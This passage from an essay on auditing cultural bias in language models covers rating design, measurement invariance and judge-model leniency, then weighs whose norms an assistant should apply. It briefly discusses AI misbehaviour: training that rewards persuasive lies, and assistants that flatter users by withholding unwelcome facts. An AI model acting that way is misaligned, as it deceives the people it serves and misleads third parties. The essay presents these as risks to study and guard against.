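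Translating a message can change how rude it is. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test prompts for six Asia-Pacific countries. The Korean team wrote both honorific and casual versions. A payment reminder in casual Korean could be rude even if its content is gentle, so the English text may have no single Korean equivalent.

### Collecting the ratings

People in each country rate how appropriate the messages are, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate). Each person should see only one version of a scenario, since someone who saw all three would notice what differed. Raters can also estimate how most people in their country would answer, which helps show whether they misread their own group.

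The number of raters depends on how precise the averages have to be:

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

Here n is the number of ratings, s is their standard deviation, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. If s is 1.5 and researchers want to estimate the average to within 0.2 points, they need about 216 ratings per country. Halving the margin to 0.1 would require about 864 ratings. With 54 ratings, the typical number per scenario in the survey of 90 societies, the margin would be 0.4.

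These numbers apply to each message. With 60 scenarios in three versions each, there are 180 messages. If each person rates 30 of them, the audit needs 216 × 180 / 30, or 1,296 people per country. Even a large sample can be unrepresentative. Surveying 216 students in a capital city gives a precise estimate of what such students think, but their parents or employers may think differently.

### A worked example

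Suppose people rate the middle version of the self-appraisal 5.2 for appropriateness in country A and 3.6 in country B. The researchers ask a model how appropriate people would consider the same message, first without naming a country and then for each country.

| | No country named | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | – | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Model's estimate | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

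The model's default is much closer to the average in A (0.2 points away) than to the average in B (1.4 points away). When the prompt names B, the estimate moves toward B's average but doesn't reach it. People's averages in the two countries differ by 1.6 points, and the model's differ by 0.6. With two countries, the ratio of the standard deviations equals the ratio of these differences, so compression is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.38.

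The error matters to a user in B because the model rates the message on the acceptable side of 4, the midpoint of the scale, while people there consider it slightly inappropriate on average.

With 216 ratings per country, the margin of error for the difference between A and B is about 0.28 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.88, which gives a compression between 0.32 and 0.45. The model clearly understates the difference for this message, but one message is little evidence about its norms in general.

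A model that was lenient about everything would also come close to A, because A is the more lenient country here. To distinguish general leniency from A's norms, the audit needs messages that B accepts more readily than A does. Suppose people in B tolerate an inflated opening price and people in A don't. A lenient model would match A on self-appraisals and B on prices, while a model with A's norms would match A on both. Including more countries also helps. If the default matched Brazil and Nigeria as well as it matched the United States, there would be little reason to call it Western.

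When many countries are compared, chance errors in the averages of people's ratings also make societies look more different than they are. If the true averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each was estimated from 54 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5, the measured averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.54. A perfect model would then score 0.93 for compression instead of 1. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by splitting each society's respondents in half and counting only the variation between societies that appeared in both halves.

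Averages can also hide how people are divided. B's average of 3.6 could come from 40 percent of people choosing 3 and 60 percent choosing 4, in which case most people have no strong opinion. It could also come from 60 percent choosing 2 and 40 percent choosing 6, in which case the employee has to find out which view her manager holds.

Researchers can compare two distributions of ratings by calculating how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. These two are 1.6 points apart by that measure, although their averages are identical. To get a distribution from a model, researchers can ask it what percentage of people would choose each number. Asking many times for the model's own rating would not work, because random variation in its answers may not resemble disagreement among people.

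### Varying the language, the country and the task

People in countries A and B may speak different languages, so a model could be responding to either the language or the country. To tell which, the audit has to combine every language with every country label.

| Language of the prompt | No country named | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's language | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| B's language | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

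Switching to B's language lowers the estimate for B by 0.6 points but the estimate for A by only 0.1. The language seems to help the model use what it knows about B. If both estimates had fallen by 0.6, the model would just be stricter in that language. The default estimate also falls by 0.7, probably because the model treats the language as a clue to the user's country.

The researchers then use the same scenario to test the assistant's ratings, advice and drafts. For ratings, they ask the model how appropriate the message is. For advice, a user asks whether to send it. For drafts, a user asks the model to write a self-appraisal. People in both countries rate the result alongside appraisals by human writers, without knowing which is which.

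To test refusals, researchers ask the model for the strong version, such as the message about a buyer who doesn't exist, and count how often it declines or adds a warning. If the refusal rate is the same for every country even though views of the bluff differ between countries, the model is applying one standard everywhere. That standard could come from a company rule about deception as easily as from American bargaining norms.

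A single combined score would hide differences between these tasks. *XL-SafetyBench* compared short questions about a local taboo with longer requests that mentioned the same taboo as a minor detail. In Türkiye, for example, throwing bread away is disrespectful, and a user might mention planning to do so while asking for help with something else. On average, ten leading models recognized the problem in 83.2 percent of the short questions but only 49.9 percent of the longer requests, and all ten did worse on the longer requests. A model might therefore rate boasts accurately but still include one when writing a self-appraisal.

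Some prompts should involve no relevant norm, as in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Otherwise a model could score well by urging modesty on every user from culture B, including those who only want their spelling checked.

Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which paraphrasing the questions could give the same model nearly opposite personality profiles. Eriksson and colleagues found that their main prompt lacked a space between two words, so they repeated part of the study with the space restored. They also tried a different question and a scale from 0 to 100. The models made societies look too similar every time.

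One answer per prompt isn't enough for precise results, even when the wording is identical. In a pilot for Pluralis, three models each answered the same prompts three times, and local raters judged the answers. A model's three answers to a prompt received the same verdict on cultural appropriateness in 72 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the country and language.

### Whether a 5 means the same thing everywhere

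The worked example assumes that people in A and B use the scale in the same way. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, expresses it roughly as follows:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is a person's answer, ξ is the underlying opinion or trait, g is the person's group, and F is the distribution of answers. If we know how much a person disapproves of a message, also knowing her country should not help us predict her rating.

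Rogoza, Zemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues (2021), in *Structure of Dark Triad dirty dozen across eight world regions*, distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also means that a given change in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in every group. With scalar invariance, people with the same level of the trait also give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in, so researchers can compare group averages. Thermometers in Celsius and kelvin have metric but not scalar invariance, because a rise of 10 degrees is the same on both but a reading of 300 means a different temperature on each.

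Personality scales often lack full scalar invariance, including scales with questions about boasting and deceit. Rogoza and colleagues tested a 12-statement questionnaire on the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) with 11,488 students in 49 countries. The students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I have used deceit or lied to get my way." The researchers found metric but not full scalar invariance between world regions. A higher average in one region could therefore mean that students there deceive people more, or only that they admit it more readily. Because of wider doubts about the questionnaire, the researchers did not interpret the regional averages.

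Rogoza and colleagues found that men scored higher on psychopathy than women everywhere except in Asia, where the difference was not reliable. They suggest that norms in Japan and Korea may discourage people from admitting to such traits. If so, the questionnaire partly measures those norms instead of psychopathy.

*Normal Personality, the Dark Triad, Proactive Attitude and Perceived Employability* does report scalar invariance for another Dark Triad questionnaire across Belgium, Switzerland and Togo, although two of the study's other scales did not reach it. Researchers therefore have to test each scale in the countries where they use it.

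Sometimes only particular questions make scores hard to compare between groups. Differential item functioning means that people with the same level of a trait tend to get different scores on a question depending on their group. Cooke, Michie and colleagues (2005) looked for this in the Psychopathy Checklist, on which trained evaluators score 20 symptoms as 0, 1 or 2. Their paper, *Assessing psychopathy in the UK*, compared 1,316 male offenders in the United Kingdom with 2,067 male offenders and psychiatric patients in North America. The same symptoms clustered together in both places, but British men got lower scores than North Americans with the same estimated level of psychopathy.

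One symptom is a grandiose sense of self-worth, which is close to self-promotion. According to the study's estimates, a man at the zero point of the trait scale had about a 50 percent chance of scoring at least 1 on this symptom in the United Kingdom and about a 75 percent chance in North America. British offenders may have boasted less, or British evaluators may have called less of what they heard "grandiose". The scores don't show which explanation is right.

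To put the two groups on a common scale, Cooke and colleagues needed some symptoms that worked alike in both places. They chose three that differed little between the groups, including manipulativeness, and treated them as fixed points. One weakness of this method is that if British evaluators were more lenient about every symptom, including these three, the calculation would count part of their leniency as a real difference in psychopathy.

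Barrett (2000), in *Test-equating based upon False Premises*, criticized Cooke and Michie's conclusion that a checklist score of 30 in North America was equivalent to 25 in Scotland. Barrett objected that the steps on the checklist are not equal units, so its scores can only rank people. The same may be true of a seven-point scale of appropriateness, so the audit should also report results that don't assume equal steps, such as the share of people in each country who rate a message below 4.

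The same questionnaire statement can work differently in two countries, even when they share a language. Trajtenberg, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy in adult male offenders from Latin America*, gave a Spanish psychopathy questionnaire to 208 prisoners in Chile and 331 in Uruguay. Seven of its 29 statements worked differently in the two countries, including one about enjoying scamming people and one about long prison sentences, which depend on the courts as well as the prisoner. Shou, Sellbom and Xu (2017), in *Psychometric Properties of the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, found that some statements on another psychopathy scale were not equivalent for Chinese and American students.

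In an audit of norms, an invalid rating scale can create a false difference between societies or hide a real one. Suppose people in countries A and B dislike a boastful message equally, but raters in B consider it rude to give anyone a low score. B will look more tolerant than it is, and a model that correctly treats the two countries alike will appear to be wrong. If people in B instead dislike the message more, their reluctance to give low scores could raise its average enough to match A's. A model that applies A's norms to B would then appear to be right.

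Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that everyone rates along with the main message, to detect differences in how people use a rating scale. They choose cases on which they expect agreement, so that any difference in the ratings reflects use of the scale. If the main message is an employee's self-appraisal, one vignette could describe an employee who presents a colleague's work as her own, and another could describe an employee who truthfully tells her manager which project she worked on.

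Suppose people in both countries rate the first vignette, the bad case, 1.2 on average, and rate the second, the harmless one, 6.2 in A and 5.2 in B. The self-appraisal rating of 5.2 in A is then (5.2 − 1.2) / (6.2 − 1.2), or 80 percent of the way from the bad case to the harmless one. The rating of 3.6 in B is (3.6 − 1.2) / (5.2 − 1.2), or 60 percent of the way. That equals 4.2 on A's scale, so the difference between the countries shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.0. If the model rated both vignettes as people in A did, whichever country the prompt named, its difference would remain 0.6. Its compression would then be 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.6, instead of 0.6 / 1.6, or 0.38.

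This correction only works if people in A and B have the same opinion of the vignettes. If people in B feel that even a truthful answer to the manager should give more credit to colleagues, their lower rating would reflect a norm, and the correction would remove part of the difference that the audit was meant to find. It is safer to use several vignettes on different subjects and report the results with and without the correction.

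Most tests for differential item functioning need several questions about the same trait, but raters in the audit answer only one about each message. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for single questions but recommends it only when no multi-question scale is available. The method also can't distinguish between opinions varying more in one group and the question measuring them less well there. The self-promotion scenarios could serve as a multi-question scale if people's ratings of them are related.

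Models need the same checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which translating a question changed models' scores by 5 to 20 percent. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody had systematically tested AI benchmarks for measurement invariance across languages. In the audit, researchers should give the model the vignettes in every language, because a model can also be more reluctant to give low scores in one language than in another.

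### Hidden yardsticks

Collecting thousands of ratings is expensive, so researchers often have another model judge the answers. If both models share the same norms, the judge will pass the answers that the audit is meant to catch. For example, a judge that rates "I led the team" as normal everywhere will not flag it when an assistant writes it for an employee in B.

A judge model can agree with people on most answers and still be consistently too lenient. The judge in *XL-SafetyBench* agreed with human annotators on 87.6 percent of 350 answers to cultural scenarios from seven countries. Suppose a judge agreed with local people about 88 percent of the time, but all its errors were too lenient. If local people found half of a model's drafts inappropriate, the judge would flag only 38 percent of them all. Researchers need to report both the number and the direction of the judge's errors for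 each country.

The judge in *XL-SafetyBench* also had the fairly easy task of deciding whether an answer explicitly recognized a particular taboo. Judging whether a self-appraisal would seem boastful in Seoul requires more knowledge of local norms. Parrish and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed poorly with people on culturally grounded questions, especially in languages with little training text.

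Human verdicts can have the same problem if they all come from one community. Some benchmarks use AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. The forum is in English, and its members choose to take part. A model that disagrees with them may be wrong, or it may be applying the norms of a society that few of them come from. If it agrees, that may be partly because its training text included the forum. A score on such a benchmark measures agreement with the forum, and researchers would need ratings from elsewhere to learn whether it measures anything broader.

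The choice of questions can also favor a model. For *XL-SafetyBench*, a language model with web search proposed the taboos, and two native speakers per country chose among them. The speakers could reject a stereotype, but they could hardly choose a norm the model had not proposed, so the benchmark may leave out the norms that models know least about. For Pluralis, regional experts and raters came up with the problems themselves.

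### What two recent benchmarks add

*XL-SafetyBench* and Pluralis are two of the most useful templates for an audit, because local people choose or write the questions, and both test norms within ordinary requests. Neither measures the three traits.

The cultural part of *XL-SafetyBench* has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. They cover gifts, food, funerals, public conduct, hierarchy and local laws, but no category covers self-promotion or bargaining. The ten leading models recognized 69.5 percent of the problems in the American scenarios and 37.7 percent in the Indian ones. Scores did not consistently favor Western countries, since the models did better on South Korea (59.8 percent) and Indonesia (52.9 percent) than on Spain (47.2 percent) and France (46.1 percent).

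Differences between the scenarios may explain much of this ranking. The American scenarios might contain more obvious problems. The benchmark also uses a different language for each country, so researchers can't tell whether models struggle with Indian norms or with Hindi. The benchmark's paper proposes comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Because every cultural scenario contains a problem, the benchmark also doesn't measure how often a model would warn users about something that would offend nobody.

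Pluralis contains 6,448 prompts for Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Most combine a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" and a photograph of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral, so the gift is harmless but offensive. Three local raters judged each answer in a sample separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. Separate ratings would also be useful in an audit of manners, because a boastful self-appraisal can be culturally inappropriate without being unsafe.

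The benchmark also reports how much local raters agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between roughly 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Where agreement is this low, a model that contradicts the majority may still give an answer that many local people would accept.

In South Korea, agreement was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Raters from an outside company judged the English prompts, while nine members of the research team, mostly graduate students, judged the Korean ones. The gap could therefore come from the difference in raters, or from Korean text bringing out finer differences of opinion. An audit should have the same bilingual people rate both versions, or assign people to a language at random.

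Pluralis can't show whether a model applies Western norms in Asia, because it includes no Western country. It also offers little basis for comparing how societies judge the same conduct, because fewer than 1 percent of its text-picture combinations appear in more than one country's set. Its raters chose between "appropriate" and "inappropriate" and scored how serious violations were, but they didn't score how acceptable the appropriate answers were. The audit needs both kinds of score, because two societies can both accept a message while one likes it much more.

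### Tracing a bias to the raters

If the audit finds that a model's default matches country A's norms, researchers can look for the cause by comparing versions of the model from each stage of training. Each version writes self-appraisals, and people in A and B rate them.

If the version trained only on general text already writes like an employee in A, raters can't have been the original cause. If the change appears after training on example answers, the people who wrote or selected those examples are the more likely source. If it appears during later training on preferences, the likely sources are the raters, their instructions, and the answers they had to choose from.

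A more direct test changes only the raters. People in A and B compare the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, and the researchers train a separate reward model on each group's choices. Each reward model then scores the three versions of the self-appraisal. If the model trained on B's choices scores "The team cut costs" highest and the model trained on A's choices scores "I led the team" highest, the raters' norms have affected the scores.

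Two reward models will differ somewhat even if their raters have the same norms. To measure this, the researchers can train two more models, each on a random half of A's raters. The difference between the A and B models is evidence of different norms only if it is clearly larger than the difference between these two.

The researchers should then train an assistant with each reward model, since training can magnify a small difference in preferences. They can also repeat the experiment with rating instructions written in B. If the assistants behave alike when raters in A and B follow the same instructions, but differently when the instructions change, recruiting raters in more countries will do little to change the assistant's manners.

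### Results that would refute the hypothesis

Researchers have to decide in advance which results would count against their hypothesis, because a hypothesis that fits every possible result is untestable. Eriksson and colleagues publicly registered their prediction about compression before testing three of their four models. They would accept the prediction only if the whole 95 percent interval for average compression was below 1.

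To test the resemblance claim, researchers could measure how much closer the default is to Western ratings than to ratings elsewhere. In the worked example, if A is Western and B is not, the default is closer to the Western rating by 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 points. They would average this difference over all the messages, including those that Western societies judge more strictly. If they decide that an average difference of at least 0.3 points would matter in practice, an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 would support the claim, and one from −0.1 to 0.2 would refute it. An interval from 0.1 to 0.6 would leave the question open, and they would need more messages or raters.

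An average advantage could still come from only one trait or one task, so the detailed results matter as well.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The default is closest to Western societies on all three traits, including where they are stricter | Strong support for the resemblance claim |
| The default is closest to Western societies on self-promotion but to others on bargaining | The model does not follow one culture's norms |
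| The default is about equally far from societies in every region | The resemblance claim is false for this model |
| The default is Western, but naming a country gives results close to local ratings | The model assumes a Western user but does not apply Western norms to everyone |
| Ratings match each society, but drafts follow a Western pattern | The model knows the local norms and does not use them when it writes |

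These verdicts would apply only to the models, languages and situations in the audit. Developers replace their models every few months, so the researchers should repeat the test on each new version. They should keep some of the messages private, because later models might otherwise learn the answers without learning the norms.

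## Whose norms should decide

An audit can show whose norms a model applies, but not whose it ought to apply. More data about human judgments won't settle that question because, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, people can be mistaken about what they ought to do, and someone still has to decide whose behavior a model should learn from. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who will continue to disagree about morality.

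There are five main answers to the question of whose norms an assistant should apply:

- one considered standard for everyone
- a common minimum that protects people from harm, with the user free to decide the rest
- the user's own norms
- the norms of the people affected, or of the place where the message arrives
- norms that people choose through a fair public procedure

Three requests show how these answers differ. An employee in Seoul led a project that cut costs by 12 percent, but out of modesty she wants her self-appraisal to say that her colleagues did it all without her. A seller who would accept $8,000 for his car wants to tell a buyer that someone else has offered $10,000, though nobody has. A woman wants help writing a refusal to her in-laws, who have asked her to give up her evening classes, in a community where people expect a daughter-in-law to obey.

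### One considered standard

One argument for a single standard is that if it is wrong to cheat a buyer in Chicago with an invented offer, a buyer in Cairo seems to deserve the same protection. A single standard also allows an assistant to object to practices that a whole society accepts, which it could not do if it always followed local opinion.

Finding the standard is difficult. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth, since the main Western ones all lead to conclusions that most people reject or leave important questions open. He lists several reasonable candidates, including ones that give priority to the worst-off, to virtues such as compassion, or to the bonds between people, an idea he links to the African philosophy of ubuntu. These could lead to different advice for the woman with the evening classes. An assistant that gave priority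 to the worst-off might ask who has the least power in the household, while one that put relationships first might look for a compromise.

Even if a company found the correct moral theory, it could not expect everyone to recognize it as correct. People who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. A company that trained its assistant on one moral doctrine would be imposing that doctrine on users who reject it. Gabriel warns that with powerful technologies this could become a form of domination.

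Defenders of a single standard can reply that an assistant always applies some standard. If its developer doesn't choose one, it will apply whatever norms it learned in training, which users will find harder to criticize than a written rule. A single standard could also be abstract enough for people to follow it in different ways.

But a more abstract standard decides fewer cases. "Be honest" doesn't settle how an assistant should handle the self-appraisal if people disagree about whether denying credit is a lie, as Chinese and Canadian adults did. Gabriel adds that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and that we may be making similar mistakes. This is a reason to avoid both deferring to whatever a society now believes and fixing one present-day standard for the whole world.

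### A minimum against harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel mentions this principle as a way to combine the user's wishes with firm limits. It seems to fit two of the requests well, since it lets the employee be as modest as she likes and the woman keep her classes, whatever other people think.

The bluff is harder to judge because an invented offer looks like fraud. Mill accepted that people in business profit from one another's losses, but not when they use force, fraud or treachery. However, he also limited harm to interests that count as rights, by law or by "tacit understanding". If everyone in a market expects sellers to invent rival offers, buyers there may have no tacit right to the truth about them. The assistant then has to consult local convention to apply a principle that was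 supposed to work everywhere.

Mill would say that disappointing the in-laws does not violate their rights, but they could also appeal to a tacit understanding that, in their community, a daughter-in-law owes them obedience. To reject that appeal, the assistant needs a view about which tacit understandings are fair.

Human rights are a more definite minimum. Gabriel notes that thinkers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. Rawls called agreement on the same principles for different reasons an overlapping consensus. The most widely accepted rights protect people from violence and similar abuse. They would matter if the in-laws threatened the woman, but they have little bearing on a car sale or a self-appraisal. A right to education might support her more directly. But Gabriel says that rights to goods and services have much less support in practice,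 and that human rights mainly govern how states treat people. It is unclear what they require of families or software.

Training can also weaken a minimum. A limit is supposed to hold however much the user would gain by breaking it, but the usual training method rewards an assistant for its total score. If a reward model adds 3 points for a persuasive sales message and subtracts 2 for a false claim in it, training will favor a persuasive lie over an honest message that isn't persuasive. Gabriel suspects that this kind of training fits theories based on rights less well than theories that add up good and bad results, though he leaves open whether engineers can solve the problem.

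### The user's own norms

The employee knows her manager, and she will lose the most if she misses a raise. An assistant that overruled her would be acting as if it knew her life better than she does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a similar reason for making many of its rules easy to override, saying that the company wants to avoid being paternalistic.

If the assistant follows the user's norms, all three users get the message they asked for. But the buyer never agreed to the seller's norms. The in-laws could also ask an assistant for a stern message demanding obedience, and it would write that as readily as the refusal. Gabriel argues that a preference about how other people should behave needs further justification before an AI system acts on it, because doing so can restrict those people's freedom.

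People's wishes can also reflect what they have learned to put up with. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone who grew up with more. A woman in the same position might ask how to give up her classes gracefully because it has never occurred to her that she could refuse.

One response is to follow the wishes she would have if she were fully informed and reasoned well. The assistant would then have to guess those wishes, and might substitute its own norms. More information also might not change what she wants. As David Hume argued, a well-informed person can still want almost anything. A safer approach would be to mention options she may not have considered, such as moving the classes to another evening, and then help with whatever she decides.

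Deferring to users can also turn into flattery. The employee may decide that modesty matters more to her than a raise. But if she says that her manager will surely see through the modesty, she is making a prediction that may be wrong. An assistant that agrees in order to please her withholds what she needs to decide. It can respect her values and still tell her that the manager may take the text literally.

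*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant instead of simply satisfying the user's preferences. People's preferences are then evidence of what that ideal requires. For example, a good human assistant writes letters in a style she would not choose herself, but she warns her employer when a letter is likely to backfire and does not help with fraud.

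However, societies may differ on what makes a good assistant. A good assistant corrects the boss in some offices but never in others. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that expectations of AI also vary between cultures. Appealing to the assistant's role therefore narrows the question without settling it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in an assistant's behavior to agree on its standards, so their proposal eventually relies on some kind of public procedure.

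### The norms of the people affected

The manager uses the self-appraisal to decide on a raise, and the buyer uses the seller's message to decide what to pay, so it makes sense to consider what these readers expect, just as guests take off their shoes in a house where the hosts do. Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from the observation that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. If appropriateness depends on the setting in this way, no single tone is correct for every self-appraisal.

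On this view, the employee's denial may do no damage if her manager in Seoul recognizes it as a courtesy, but a manager in Chicago would probably believe it. The invented offer may be harmless between two dealers who both discount such claims, but it could cost a tourist $2,000. A rule for everyone would not account for these differences between listeners.

It works less well for the woman, because it isn't clear whose norms count. If the in-laws' expectations decide, she has to obey them. But the decision affects her more than anyone else, since they are asking her to give up the classes. Others in the community, such as her husband, her parents and other young wives, may also think the in-laws are asking too much. In the PACT study, people agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. An assistant that told the woman "your culture expects you to obey" would be taking a side in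 a local dispute, probably that of the older and more powerful people.

Gabriel considers a version of this answer in which an AI system follows the principles of the society where it is used. He thinks this is only a partial answer, because a widely supported practice can still be oppressive, and ruling a territory doesn't give someone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Following local principles also doesn't help when a message crosses a border between societies with different principles. The psychologist Joshua Greene calls it the tragedy of commonsense morality when decent people come into conflict because they have different ideas of what is right.

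A defender could argue for deferring only to norms that the people burdened by them also accept. That fits Rawls's idea that people should live under principles they endorse, and the woman's request is good evidence that she does not endorse this norm. But Sen's point makes the test hard to apply more widely, because if most daughters-in-law say they accept the norm, they may mean it or may never have had a choice.

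An assistant can also use local norms without deferring to them. It can tell the woman that her in-laws would probably take a blunt refusal as an insult, and help her refuse in words they would find respectful. Their norms then affect the wording of her refusal but not her decision to refuse.

### A fair public procedure

If no group's norms have a special claim, people could choose the rules together. One way to find fair rules is to imagine people choosing them behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests using this thought experiment for AI.

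The car sale shows how this could work. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $10,500, and the bluff raises the price from $9,000 to $10,000. The seller gains exactly what the buyer loses, so someone who could be either gains nothing from the bluff on average. Now suppose the buyer would pay only $9,500. He walks away, and they lose a sale that would have made them $1,500 better off in total. Across both cases, the person behind the veil loses on average, so she has a reason to rule out the bluff.

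This argument depends on a dollar mattering equally to both sides. If the sellers are poor farmers and the buyers are large wholesalers, people who gave priority to the worst-off might allow the bluff. The family case is also complicated, because in many families the same woman is a daughter-in-law first and a mother-in-law later. Someone behind the veil might accept deference as something she would give in youth and receive in old age, though she couldn't be sure of living long enough or having a son who marries.

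Another weakness of imagined agreement is that nobody has actually agreed, so the people imagining it can easily conclude that everyone would choose what they already believe. Real votes avoid this, and Gabriel thinks they can also make a decision legitimate, because people have endorsed it themselves. But votes can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three equal groups rank what an assistant should do about the seller's bluff.

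| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Write it with a warning | Write it |
| 2 | Write it with a warning | Write it | Refuse |
| 3 | Write it | Refuse | Write it with a warning |

Group 3 finds a lecture more annoying than a refusal. Two of the three groups prefer refusing over writing with a warning, two prefer writing with a warning over simply writing it, and two prefer simply writing it over refusing. Each option loses to another, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. Gabriel accepts this, but agrees with Sen that people can still design procedures that work reasonably well.

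For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and less often on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

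The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people just as often without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without being given the Spec. Participants also had to read English, and the prompts covered topics such as political neutrality and empathy, not boasting or bargaining.

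OpenAI also kept the final decision. Its staff adopted some proposals, rejected or postponed others, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements based on public input. A consultation like this can inform a company's rules but doesn't give them the legitimacy of a vote.

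Combining people's opinions can also remove the disagreement that made them worth collecting. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for judging answers to 986 prompts. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for a neutral answer without moral or religious comment, while others called for including the Islamic context or criticizing men's power over women.

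The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. The list for polygyny kept the neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but dropped the Islamic context and the criticism of male power. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often favor the dominant views among participants. Few people in rural Senegal could have taken part, since participants had to read English.

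In a follow-up, people ranked new answers to some of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60 percent of the time. Rules that reflect the crowd's opinion fairly well can therefore still suit many individuals badly.

### Where the answers part

The table shows what each answer would probably mean for the three requests. Its entries for the single standard are based on one that puts honesty and personal freedom first.

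| Whose norms decide | Employee denies credit | Seller invents an offer | Woman refuses her in-laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | Suggest a modest but true version | Refuse | Help |
| A minimum against harm | Help | Refuse, unless buyers have no right to expect the truth | Help |
| The user | Help | Help | Help |
| The people affected | Help if the manager will recognize the modesty | Help only if the buyer expects bluffs | Depends on whether her view or her in-laws' view counts |
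| A public procedure | Depends on the vote | Probably refuse, behind a veil of ignorance | Probably help, behind a veil of ignorance |

The answers disagree most about the bluff, because it benefits the seller and leaves someone else worse off. The user's norms have a much stronger claim when she is the one who loses by following them, as the employee mostly is. Her manager also has some interest in accurate information. If the company is deciding whom to put in charge of the next project, a false denial could mislead it and leave a colleague with a job he can't do. "We cut costs by 12 percent" is still modest and avoids that problem, so an assistant has good reason to suggest it under any of the five answers.

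Most of the answers favor helping the woman refuse, but their different reasons make the case harder than its row suggests. Those who want a single standard might appeal to her equality, while those who favor the user's norms would help only because she asked. The difference becomes important if she changes her mind and asks for help obeying. An assistant that helped her for the sake of equality might try to talk her out of it, while one that helped because she asked would write the letter.

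### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI combines several of the five answers. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec sets limits that nobody can override, on such things as violence and mass surveillance. Within those limits, OpenAI wants to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible. The remaining rules are defaults. Users can change some of these only by saying so explicitly, while context alone can change the others, which OpenAI calls guidelines.

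This difference matters for honesty. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, covered in the blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were defaults that users could change only explicitly. Under that rule, an assistant should not tell polite lies just because the user seems to be in Seoul. OpenAI also ruled out white lies in that version, even "it's nice to meet you".

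Later updates are relevant to the other two requests. According to the release notes, OpenAI added a section in October 2025 about supporting users' ties with other people, which users cannot override. The section discourages anything that could isolate the user, and its examples include relationship advice. An assistant should therefore be wary of urging the woman to cut off her in-laws, though it can still help her refuse one demand. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The seller might introduce such a premise by insisting that buyers everywhere expect invented offers.

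Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is stricter about honesty. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it talks with, even with white lies. The rule covers what Claude sincerely asserts, not persuasive writing or fiction that a user requests. Claude could therefore draft the employee's self-appraisal without lying, because the employee is making the statement. Whether it should draft the seller's bluff depends more on the harm to the buyer. If Claude did the bargaining itself, it would have to be honest with the buyer but would not have to represent the buyer's interests.

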